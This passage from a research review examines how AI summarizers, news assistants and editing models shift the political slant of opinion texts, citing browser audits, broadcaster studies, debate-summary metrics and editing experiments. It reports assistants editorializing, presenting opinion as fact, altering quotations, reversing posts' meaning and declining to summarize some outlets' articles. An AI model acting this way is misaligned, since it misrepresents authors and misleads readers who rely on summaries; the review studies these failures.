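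The summaries also contained less of the author's voice. Among articles with a personal tone, 72.7% had more impersonal summaries, and 78.0% of the 2,305 most engaging articles had less engaging ones. Xia and colleagues count the more impersonal tone as an improvement in journalistic quality, which makes sense for a news report but less so for an op-ed, whose purpose is to present the author's opinion.

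Texts made up mainly of opinions or personal experiences received the highest score for personal tone. Only 996 articles, or 7%, received it, and they are the closest thing in the audit to a sample of op-eds. Each browser produced between 270 and 361 summaries with that score. A summary could score lower because it left out the author's opinions or because it carefully attributed them, and the scores don't show which happened.

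### Uneven treatment of left and right

Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Chrome softened 28% of right-leaning articles and 30% of left-leaning ones, and Comet softened 19% and 21%, so the overall difference comes from Edge. Part of Edge's gap could be due to the scale, because a move from far right to moderately right counts as softening, and the judge labelled 199 articles far right but only 15 far left. But even if Edge softened all 199, it must also have softened at least 48% of the moderately right-leaning articles to reach 53%.

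All three browsers also tempered articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles critical of Republicans, on average 41.2% against 22.6%. To look for an explanation, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles, five for each combination of party and stance, and their 60 summaries. They noticed that praise often lies in framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism tends to be the substance of an article. They also found that articles critical of Republicans were usually about that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles praising Republicans. The labels for the whole collection fit this second pattern, with 27% of anti-Democratic articles also labelled pro-Republican and 14% of anti-Republican articles also labelled pro-Democratic.

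Both explanations are plausible, but they don't account for the whole gap. If praise were generally easier to lose, the browsers should also have tempered pro-Democratic articles much more often than anti-Democratic ones, but the rates were similar, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

The second explanation is meant to show why summaries tempered 33.3% of anti-Democratic articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones, a gap of 10.7 points. Articles that criticized one party and praised the other were 13 percentage points more common in the anti-Democratic group. If summaries tempered the criticism in these mixed articles 40 points more often than in the rest, that would explain 0.13 × 40, or about 5 points of the gap. Mixed articles would explain the whole gap only if summaries tempered about 93% of them and 11% of the others, which is hard to believe. Xia and colleagues say only that the difference arises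 "at least partially" from the articles.

Judge errors may explain some of the rest. The judge labelled 8,739 articles neutral toward Republicans and only 835 favourable. If it misread 2% of neutral articles as favourable, about 175 of the 835 favourable labels, or a fifth, would be wrong. The judge would then label many of those articles' summaries neutral, and the articles would count as tempered. The same number of errors would be only 4% of the 4,203 articles labelled critical. Comparing each label's total before and after summarizing largely avoids this problem, and the last three columns of the table show these changes.

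| Stance | Articles | Tempered, on average | Edge total | Chrome total | Comet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | −20% | −19% | −15% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | −33% | −25% | −22% |

By this measure, Chrome and Comet reduced praise and criticism of Republicans by similar amounts, so much of their apparent asymmetry may come from judge errors. Edge still cut the number of pro-Republican texts by more than twice as much as the number of anti-Republican ones. All three browsers also reduced criticism of Democrats more than criticism of Republicans, which suggests a shift toward the Democrats. But the ideology labels suggest the opposite for Chrome and Comet, which lost a larger share of left-leaning texts than of right-leaning ones. The audit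 therefore gives good evidence of a directional shift in Edge but only mixed evidence for the other two.

Edge's wording supports this conclusion. Comet wrote that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether Trump is responsible" before reporting the argument. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. These openings are too rare to explain the whole difference, but they suggest that Edge sometimes aims for neutrality when it detects a pro-Republican text. Xia and colleagues also conclude that Edge may be biased in this respect. They couldn't see Edge's hidden instructions, so the cause remains unknown.

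The direction of the shift also depends on the topic. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. These results don't fit the idea that browsers move all political articles toward a single neutral point, and a campaigner would need to know how a browser treats her issue.

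The outlet may matter too. Summaries softened 62% of the right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets. They might therefore weaken a conservative guest columnist's position more in a liberal newspaper than elsewhere. But the judge may instead have misread more of these unusual articles and then labelled their summaries correctly.

### Thin validation and missing outlets

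Xia and colleagues checked their political labels on only 25 articles and 75 summaries. GPT-5.2, the judge, gave the same ideological label as a human annotator 80% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (79%). But about two-thirds of all the texts in the audit were labelled neutral, so a judge that always answered "neutral" might have scored about 67%. The sample has too few slanted texts to show whether the judge recognizes left-wing and right-wing writing equally well. The audit also lacks the controls needed to test whether the judge rates texts as more neutral because they are shorter.

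The audit's results apply most directly to American news in English. A reporter's slant is often implicit and easy for a summary to lose. An op-ed states its position outright, so a summary may preserve it better. But an op-ed also has more anger and more of the author's voice to lose, and the audit can't show which effect is larger.

Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart, one of the best-known right-wing outlets in the United States, and ZeroHedge, a financial blog, but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages, even though the articles were accessible. The figures for right-leaning articles therefore exclude Breitbart. Comet's refusal messages for Breitbart cited the settings of the user or the user's organization. A refusal doesn't misrepresent the author, but readers who rely on summaries won't encounter her argument.

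It's unclear whether AI companies or publishers were responsible for the refusals, since either can block access. According to *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from accessing its content, and ChatGPT appears to comply. An audit that recorded the reason for each refusal could show whether browsers refuse one side's advocacy texts more often.

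### Opinion and fact in news assistants

In December 2024, BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles as sources. Search Engine Journal's *91% of AI News Responses Show Problems, BBC Finds* reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems and that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or invented. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the errors were more frequent than expected and included "the conflation of opinion and fact".

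The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In their *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants, collected in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

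Two of the criteria are directly relevant to advocacy. In 6% of the answers, the assistant seriously confused opinion with fact or credited an opinion to the wrong person. Asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim taken from a Czech radio interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as if it were undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. In both cases, the assistant strengthened the speaker's position by omitting the attribution. In the browser audit, by contrast, most summaries kept an article's slant, and those that changed it weakened it more often than they strengthened it.

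The other criterion was editorializing, which the study defines as adding a viewpoint or value judgement that the cited source does not contain. Journalists found serious cases in 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to their own organization's content, and in 11% of Gemini's. ChatGPT, for instance, called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported what critics said.

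An assistant can also leave out one side of a debate entirely. Copilot based an answer about China's exports on an article about a radio debate, but gave only one debater's view and didn't mention the other debater.

These problems may be getting rarer. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share that seriously confused opinion and fact fell from 12% in the first round to 3% in the second, and editorializing also declined. The drop is probably too large to be chance, even though the second figure is based on only 237 answers. But the researchers had also changed some of the questions and product versions, and the journalists' standards may have differed too. The rate of opinion presented as fact ranged from 1% to 17% across the participating organizations. Each organization judged the treatment of its own work, and they have a stake in how AI companies use that work.

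### Why the assistants looked less accurate

Xia and colleagues report the share of sentences that the source supports, while the EBU and BBC report the share of answers with at least one problem. A summary of ten sentences with one error scores 90% by the first method and counts as a failure by the second. In the browser audit, 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's were accurate in every sentence, so between 58% and 88% had at least one unsupported or contradicted sentence, depending on the browser. Journalists found a problem, large or small, in 81% of assistant answers, which is within that range. The comparison is rough, because the journalists also assessed context and sourcing, and the browser audit counted true background information as unsupported if it was missing from the article.

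The assistants also had a harder task than a browser summarizing an open page, because they had to find suitable sources and combine them. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer that named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. An assistant summarizing a current article about his successor would be much less likely to make that mistake.

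More recent evidence supports this explanation. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one, and chatbots that found the right source almost always answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. The questions concerned names, places and figures, so the results can't show whether chatbots have improved at attributing opinions.

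No third round of the broadcasters' study seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest successor is a test of how AI tools handle foreign propaganda, run by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

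A chatbot scores better on that test when it contradicts a text, which is the right response when someone asks whether a false story is true. But a chatbot could pass the test and still insert its own rebuttals into summaries of honest advocacy, and none of these audits measured how often that happens.

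## Summaries of debates and consultations

A parliamentary debate or public consultation has dozens or thousands of contributors, and a summary has to leave most of them out. Suppose five residents speak for a ban on betting advertisements at a council hearing and five speak against it. A summary reports four of the supporters and one of the opponents, each in words the speaker would accept. A councillor who reads it will think the town wants the ban. A sentence-by-sentence check against the transcript, like the one in the browser audit, would not catch the problem, because no sentence in the summary is false or softened.

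A summary that leaves out a group can also leave out its arguments. American agencies have to invite public comments on proposed rules and answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* (2026), which tests comments written by models, also examined real ones. Industry mostly wrote about costs, law firms wrote about the agency's legal authority, and unions wrote about safety. No single group raised all the concerns, so an official who reads a summary that omits the unions might never learn of the safety objection.

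### Measuring the balance of a debate

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) represents a debate as a graph whose points are the provisions of a proposal and the arguments speakers make. Each argument supports or attacks a provision or another argument. Every point has a base score between 0 and 1, set at 0.5 for provisions and 0.2 for arguments. Supporting arguments raise this score and attacking arguments lower it.

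The calculation first combines all the supporters of a point into one number, S, and all its attackers into another, A. Two arguments with strengths a and b combine to a + b − ab, so each extra argument adds less than the one before. Arguments of strength 0.2 combine to 0.2 for one, 0.36 for two and 0.488 for three. If v is the base score, then

strength = v + (1 − v) × (S − A) when support is greater

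strength = v − v × (A − S) when attack is greater or the two are equal

With three supports and three attacks, S and A are both 0.488 and the proposal stays at 0.5. If a summary drops two of the attacks, A falls to 0.2 and the strength becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.644

Dropping two objections can make an evenly contested proposal seem to have net support, even if the summary reports all four remaining arguments correctly. Dropping two supporting arguments instead would give the proposal a score of 0.356. If the summary drops the two objections but keeps an argument that attacks the remaining one, that objection weakens from 0.2 to 0.16 and the proposal's score rises to 0.664.

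### A contested provision that seemed popular

Cunningham and colleagues tried the method on two European Parliament debates from 2006–2008, summarized by two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet. One provision, in a resolution on the internal market and globalization, called for the European Union to continue the Better Regulation programme. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The table shows this provision (number 15) and six others from the same debate.

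| Provision | Debate | Sonnet's summary | Haiku's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A standard embedding measure scored the summaries of both debates between 0.82 and 0.84, so it would not have detected the difference.

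For provision 15, Haiku's summary had three sentences that counted as support and one as an attack, while Sonnet's had five supporting and six attacking. The three supports and one attack left in the worked example give only 0.644 by themselves, so for Haiku's summary to reach 0.89, its supporting sentences must have gained strength from others in the summary. This may be partly an artefact, because sentences in the graph of a summary can support one another in a circle, whereas an argument in the graph of the debate can support or attack only earlier arguments.

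The number of arguments also affects the measure. Twenty supports and ten attacks give a strength of 0.548. A proportionate summary with four supports and two attacks gives 0.615, because each side's combined score approaches 1 as arguments are added and the difference between the two scores shrinks. Each debate contained over 100 arguments, so its strength could be near 0.5 even if the two sides were unequal.

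The plain share of arguments in favour avoids this problem. Averaged over the provisions of the second debate, it was 50% in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's. Haiku's summary therefore seems to have shifted the balance towards the arguments in favour, while the evidence that Sonnet's did so is weaker.

The labels are also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled which sentences supported or attacked which others, and it agreed with human coders on 68% of a test set. The only attack in the summary of the Better Regulation debate came from Kyriacos Triantaphyllides, who criticized the whole report for favouring large companies, which is not clearly an objection to the programme. But a reader can see without a graph that Haiku's summary left out most of the criticism that Sonnet's kept.

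### Whose speeches survive

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) examines which speakers language models tend to leave out of debate summaries. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model, Qwen3, then reconstructed each speech from the summary alone, and the study used embeddings to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original. If a summary omits a speaker or credits their argument to someone else, that speaker's reconstruction will be empty or wrong.

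An invented debate about spending money on doughnuts shows why it is useful to compare summaries with debates speaker by speaker. John supports the spending, and Paul calls it a waste. Comparing the whole summary with the whole debate gave a score of 0.72 to a version that swapped their positions and 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. Comparing them speaker by speaker ranked the paraphrase higher, at 0.56 against 0.50.

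In the real debates, the order in which people spoke had the largest effect on how well the summaries represented them. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while the smaller Gemma 3 and Phi-4 models gave more weight to the last speakers and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce this bias, and with GPT-5 it lowered the scores of speakers throughout the debate.

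Summarizing in stages worked better than summarizing in one step. The model first summarized each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then summarized the material under each heading across all speeches, and finally combined the results. The table gives the scores implied by the study's regression, first for one-step summaries and then for staged ones.

| Model | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
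|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |

When Claude and GPT-5 summarized a debate in stages, their summaries represented speakers in the middle better, though part of this gain came from representing the opening speakers less well. Phi-4's summaries represented speakers more equally when it worked in stages, but still represented all of them poorly.

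Cunningham and colleagues found that, after controlling for speaking order, the Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more completely than others. Phi-4 did the same once the staged method had recovered enough speakers to compare. The gap was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries kept, rather than in the accuracy of what they kept. A summary can therefore shift the debate to the left without misstating anyone's position. However, the regression did not control for the length or subject of the speeches, either of which could explain some of the gap.

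Speakers of languages with little text online also scored lower, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of the difference may come from the embeddings, which are less reliable in those languages.

### Rare opinions in large consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared summaries by 18 models and found that they represented minority opinions less well than others. For this part of the study, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Each also said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. A classifier trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

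People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07.

The study also used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored about 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. But the classifier might just be worse at matching vague or unusual opinions to any summary. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is better than general-purpose models but still moderate.

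Few people both felt outnumbered and made unusual arguments. Many who felt outnumbered held common views or were merely unsure, and people who made unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual. Neither group is the same as the losing side of a vote, so the results don't show that summaries favour whichever side has more supporters.

Giving a rare opinion less space can also be fair. A summary meant to show how many people support tariffs should reflect the numbers, but one meant to help officials find problems with a rule should include each serious objection, even if only one person raised it.

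Models that accurately identify whether comments support or oppose a proposal can still differ in how they describe the arguments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. On average, each model identified support or opposition correctly in 93% to 96% of a checked sample. When the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 different themes and Mistral Medium 137. Some of this difference is in wording, since two labels can mean the same thing.

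The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models were given a list of 17 categories drawn up by experts, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them. After seeing the models' labels, a human annotator revised her own, often adding a framing that none of the models had produced. An official who gets an accurate count and a tidy list of themes might still miss an argument that would have changed the rule.

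### Why centrist views seem to disappear

Single-article tests mostly found movement toward the centre, while tests with several articles found movement away from it. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 models sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Equal representation would give each group about a third of the summary content. A classifier estimated that, depending on the model, the centre's share was only 4% to 22%, the left's 25% to 54% and the right's 38% to 66%.

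Differences between the models can't fully explain the different results, because both kinds of test included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It rarely produced a recognizably right-leaning summary in Kennedy and colleagues' single-article test, even when asked for one. Its summaries in Huang and colleagues' test were 54% right-leaning and 7% centrist.

The judges are a likelier cause. Kennedy and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, which overuses the centre label. Huang and colleagues used a smaller classifier based on BERT and compared its results with the expected third, not with its own labels for the source articles. If that classifier recognized only one centrist passage in five and never labelled a partisan passage as centrist, a balanced summary would appear about 7% centrist, well within the range they found.

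"Centre" also has several meanings. Xia and colleagues used it to mean an absence of ideological bias, while Wang and colleagues also included a balance of left and right perspectives. In Huang and colleagues' collection, an article is centrist if its outlet is rated centrist.

These meanings come apart when a summary reports both sides of a dispute:

> Conservative columnists call the new tax theft. Progressive columnists call it long overdue.

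A judge who reads the two sentences together could reasonably label them centrist because they balance two views. A classifier applied to each sentence separately, as in one of Huang and colleagues' fairness measures, may label one left and the other right. The same summary would then count as centrist in one study and as having no centrist content in the other.

Some centrist material may really be lost. If three articles report the same vote and two of them add a strong opinion, those two contain more distinctive material for a model asked to write a comprehensive summary. The facts in the centrist article would survive, but a classifier couldn't attribute them to that article.

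A summary that reports only the two extremes does more harm to someone who wants a compromise, such as the same tax at half the rate, because it leaves out what she is demanding. Neither study tested this, because most of their centrist articles were centrist only by label and didn't argue for a middle course. Adding op-eds that argue for compromise to the balanced sets, then having both judges score the same sets and their summaries, would help show whether summaries leave out moderate advocates' positions.

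Prompts asking for fairness had mixed effects. In all three model families, they led summaries to mention a smaller share of the people and organizations in the articles. A summary can become more balanced in tone while leaving out more of them.

### A separate summary for each side

Writing a separate summary for each side makes it harder to leave either out. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested this approach with PoliSum, a collection of 907 American controversies. Each has about ten passages from op-eds and other commentary, roughly half from the left and half from the right, and a human-written sentence summarizing each side. Models received the passages mixed together and had to write both summaries. The passages are much closer to advocacy than the news articles used in most other tests.

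Six political science students rated 80 summaries from each of three models, as well as the human-written summaries. They judged whether each summary correctly conveyed a side's stance, how strongly the side held it and how far its members agreed. GPT-4o scored 3.2 on all three criteria, compared with 2.9 for the human-written summaries. Its summaries were about twice as long, which may have raised its scores, but the result suggests even a model from 2024 could usually distinguish the sides and report how strongly they felt.

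Deas and McKeown nevertheless conclude that all 11 systems they tested struggled to produce faithful summaries, but the automatic scores behind that conclusion are poor evidence of faithfulness. The measures they used reward close matches, so sentences copied from the sources scored far higher. One measure gave 94.4 out of 100 to a summary of the right's view of Attorney General William Barr's testimony and 0.8 to the matching summary of the left's view, although Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable errors in either.

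A more convincing problem is that models often relied on a few passages to represent an entire side. They took most from the first passage and somewhat more from long passages than from short ones. They took less from the calmest and most heated passages than from those in between. For example, the human summary says that the right applauded Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, while Mistral's says that Republicans broke no norms in confirming her, which is one specific defence of the decision. A summary can therefore leave out an advocate's argument in favour of one from an ally whose passage happened to come first, and readers may mistake that ally's reasoning for the view of the whole side.

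### Merging opinions before writing

Most summarizers select which opinions to include as they write. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separate selection from writing. In their test on film reviews, a model first recorded whether each critic liked or disliked aspects such as the plot, the script and the pacing. A calculation then found the set of verdicts that differed least from the critics' own verdicts overall, averaging the results if several sets tied. Finally, a language model turned the merged verdicts into prose.

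When a summary is chosen to minimize disagreement, the result depends on how disagreement is measured. Suppose four campaigners support both a ban and a fine, while a fifth opposes both. If each verdict that a person rejects counts as one point of disagreement, "yes to both" has the lowest total, 2. Minimizing the total amounts to a majority vote on each question, and here it leaves out the dissenter's view. Minimizing the largest disagreement with any one person leads instead to "yes to one, no to the other", which gives one person as much influence as four. There are two ways to do that, and averaging them makes opinion look evenly split on both measures. Someone has to choose between such rules, but at least the choice is visible and open to challenge.

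GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they covered the critics' opinions and how clearly they showed disagreement. The table compares the method that merged opinions before writing with one that gave the model all the reviews and had it combine them as it wrote.

| Model | Coverage of opinions | Disagreement shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.45 → 6.89 | 1.18 → 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.84 → 7.21 | 3.25 → 6.79 |
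| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 → 7.03 | 6.68 → 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 → 7.13 | 6.36 → 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 → 6.88 | 6.66 → 5.13 |

Merging greatly improved the summaries from the two Llama models, which were often incomplete or unreliable without it. It made little difference to the Qwen models, and with it GPT-5's summaries showed disagreement less clearly. The method is therefore most useful to people who rely on small models, perhaps because they can't send confidential submissions to an outside company. Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries for 50 films and saw much the same pattern, but they had chosen films where the methods' scores clearly differed.

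Film reviews suit this method because nearly all critics discuss the same few aspects. Speakers in a debate, however, can support the same provision for incompatible reasons, and a merged verdict of "mostly in favour" would omit their reasons, hedges and anger. A better version for debates would merge the arguments for and against each provision and name who made them. The staged summaries of parliamentary speeches already contain most of that material.

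## Editing experiments and the causes of drift

A summary has to leave things out, so cutting alone might explain why it drifts from its source. In an editing experiment, a model polishes or rewrites a text without needing to shorten it, often with an instruction to keep the meaning. If the stance still shifts, compression can't be the whole explanation. An edited text also stays in the writer's own voice, so a judge can't mistake careful attribution of claims to the writer for neutrality.

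### Small edits that favour one side

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who devised the linear formula for drift, had nine models edit short texts on 13 contested topics. Eight of the models have downloadable weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One task was to improve old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other was to turn single-sentence arguments into posts about abortion and seven other topics, including gun control and the death penalty. The models were told to keep the user's voice and meaning and to write two or three sentences, so they rarely had much to cut.

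To score a text, the researchers used five embedding models. Each one compares the text with the average embedding of human-written texts in favour and the average embedding of those against, then turns the two similarities into a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score is a weighted average, in which the more accurate embedding models count for more. If the original scores x and the edited version scores y, the bias is

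β = y − x

For example, one person posted, apparently with some sarcasm, that trying to make the world better "makes me ugly", and added a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B changed this to "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97, a bias of 0.26 when calculated from the unrounded scores.

Averaging β over equal numbers of supporting and opposing posts largely cancels flattening and leaves the directional shift. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average was clearly above zero on five of the six Twitter topics and below zero on atheism. The other models and the other task gave broadly similar results, though the bias was too small to distinguish from chance for a few combinations of model and topic.

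### The reversals

Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude edits that crossed 0.5 from their main analysis, because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted her. An op-ed writer doesn't get to approve the summaries that readers see, so for summaries these reversals matter most. The paper reports them separately, and the table gives the rates for two of the models on nine topics.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for |
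|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| School uniforms | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
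| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The classifiers labelled 60.8% of posts against feminism as feminist after Gemma edited them, and 18.8% after GPT-5.6 Luna did. Across topics, Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma but mostly in the same directions, except on atheism. Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors. The classifiers mislabelled 18% of the human-written posts about feminism, and if most of those errors were on posts opposing it, similar errors could account for much of Luna's 18.8%. Gemma's rate is too high to explain this way unless the classifiers do much worse on edited posts than on human-written ones.

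Several of the published examples are real reversals, and they suggest that the models missed the irony. One post exclaimed over ice cracking in the summer and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A small Mistral model took the alarm literally and ended its version with "#ClimateAction". Instructing a model to keep the meaning doesn't help when it has misread the text. Op-eds give a model more context than tweets do, but columnists use irony too.

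### Do the models' own opinions leak into their edits?

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had models complete a sentence beginning "Regarding feminism, I believe that" and equivalent sentences for the other topics. The more a model's statement favoured a position, the more its edits tended to shift posts toward that position (correlation 0.41). They suggest that the models' opinions influence the edits.

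The square of 0.41 is about 0.17, so stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias. That may be an overestimate, because the same classifiers scored both the statements and the edits. If they tend to label fluent machine-written prose on some topic as supportive, both scores will rise together. The result also comes from five models and six topics, and the models largely agreed with one another, so there is less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

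Atheism does not fit the pattern, because the models described it favourably when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it. The results for the two politicians also fit the theory poorly. Gemma's average edit favoured both Clinton and Trump, but a model with a consistent partisan leaning should have favoured only one.

A cheerful style might explain these exceptions better than an opinion does. A warmer post about a politician reads as support, whoever the politician is. In the atheism set, the posts labelled "against" include expressions of Christian faith, and a warm rewrite of a sceptical post might resemble these. Gemma changed a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one saying that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us". One of the three requests in the test was for a "more engaging" post, which encourages this style. Nobody has tested this explanation, and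 it does little to explain the shift toward gun control.

The evidence that an opinion can influence an edit is firmer when the opinion comes from the instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues put one of six political sentences before Gemma's usual instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to its liberal counterpart. The edits shifted accordingly, even though the model was still instructed to keep the user's meaning. On abortion, the bias in favour weakened and eventually reversed as the sentence became more conservative. A leaning acquired in training may affect edits in the same way, but the experiment didn't vary the training.

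Results from writing tasks also suggest that a model's own stance somewhat affects what it writes. *IssueBench* (2025) tested whether models would take a position they had been told to take, such as that AI regulation is good. The stronger a model's default stance on an issue, the harder it was to steer the model away from it. If summaries work similarly, models are most likely to flatten or shift the stance of texts that argue against something the models strongly favour.

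### One line in Grok's instructions

Companies can also shift the stance of a model's output without retraining the model. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that asks the chatbot Grok for background on a post. X publishes the instructions that Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run the feature themselves and change the instructions line by line. Grok explained each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times, using three bullet points each time. GPT-5.4 then labelled each of the resulting 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

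For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The gap in support was 24 percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for repeated claims about the same post.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers removed each in turn and measured the gap again. Only one made a significant difference, the instruction to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects.) Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was distinguishable from zero. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so it would have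 been hard to predict its effect on the subject from reading it.

The audit covers one topic, and the posts date from 2016. It measures which side the added context helps, not whether the context is true. Some sample claims in GPT-5.4's instructions were plain statistics labelled by the side they favour, so a true and relevant fact could count as pro-life. But because only one line changed while the posts and the model stayed the same, the audit identifies a cause, which very few studies of drift do.

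### From one edit to a whole population

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a bias of a few hundredths in one post, which matters little on its own, can grow when the same language model edits everyone's posts, because people respond to edited posts and the model then edits their responses. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person keeps returning partway to their original opinion and otherwise moves toward what their contacts seem to think.

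The simplest case is a population in which everyone starts with the same opinion, x₀, and is equally stubborn. Let s be stubbornness, the weight a person gives to her original opinion. The rest of the weight, 1 − s, goes to the posts she reads, which the AI has edited according to the linear formula. Her next opinion is then

next x = s·x₀ + (1 − s)·[m·x + (1 − m)·ν]

Take a stubbornness of 0.3, m = 0.9, a neutral point of 0.8 and a starting opinion of 0.5. Editing the first posts once changes their stance to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. After reading them, people hold the opinion 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. They write new posts at 0.521, which the AI edits to 0.549, and so on. After three rounds, opinion stands at 0.543. It stops moving when the next opinion equals the current one:

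x = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.206 / 0.37 ≈ 0.557

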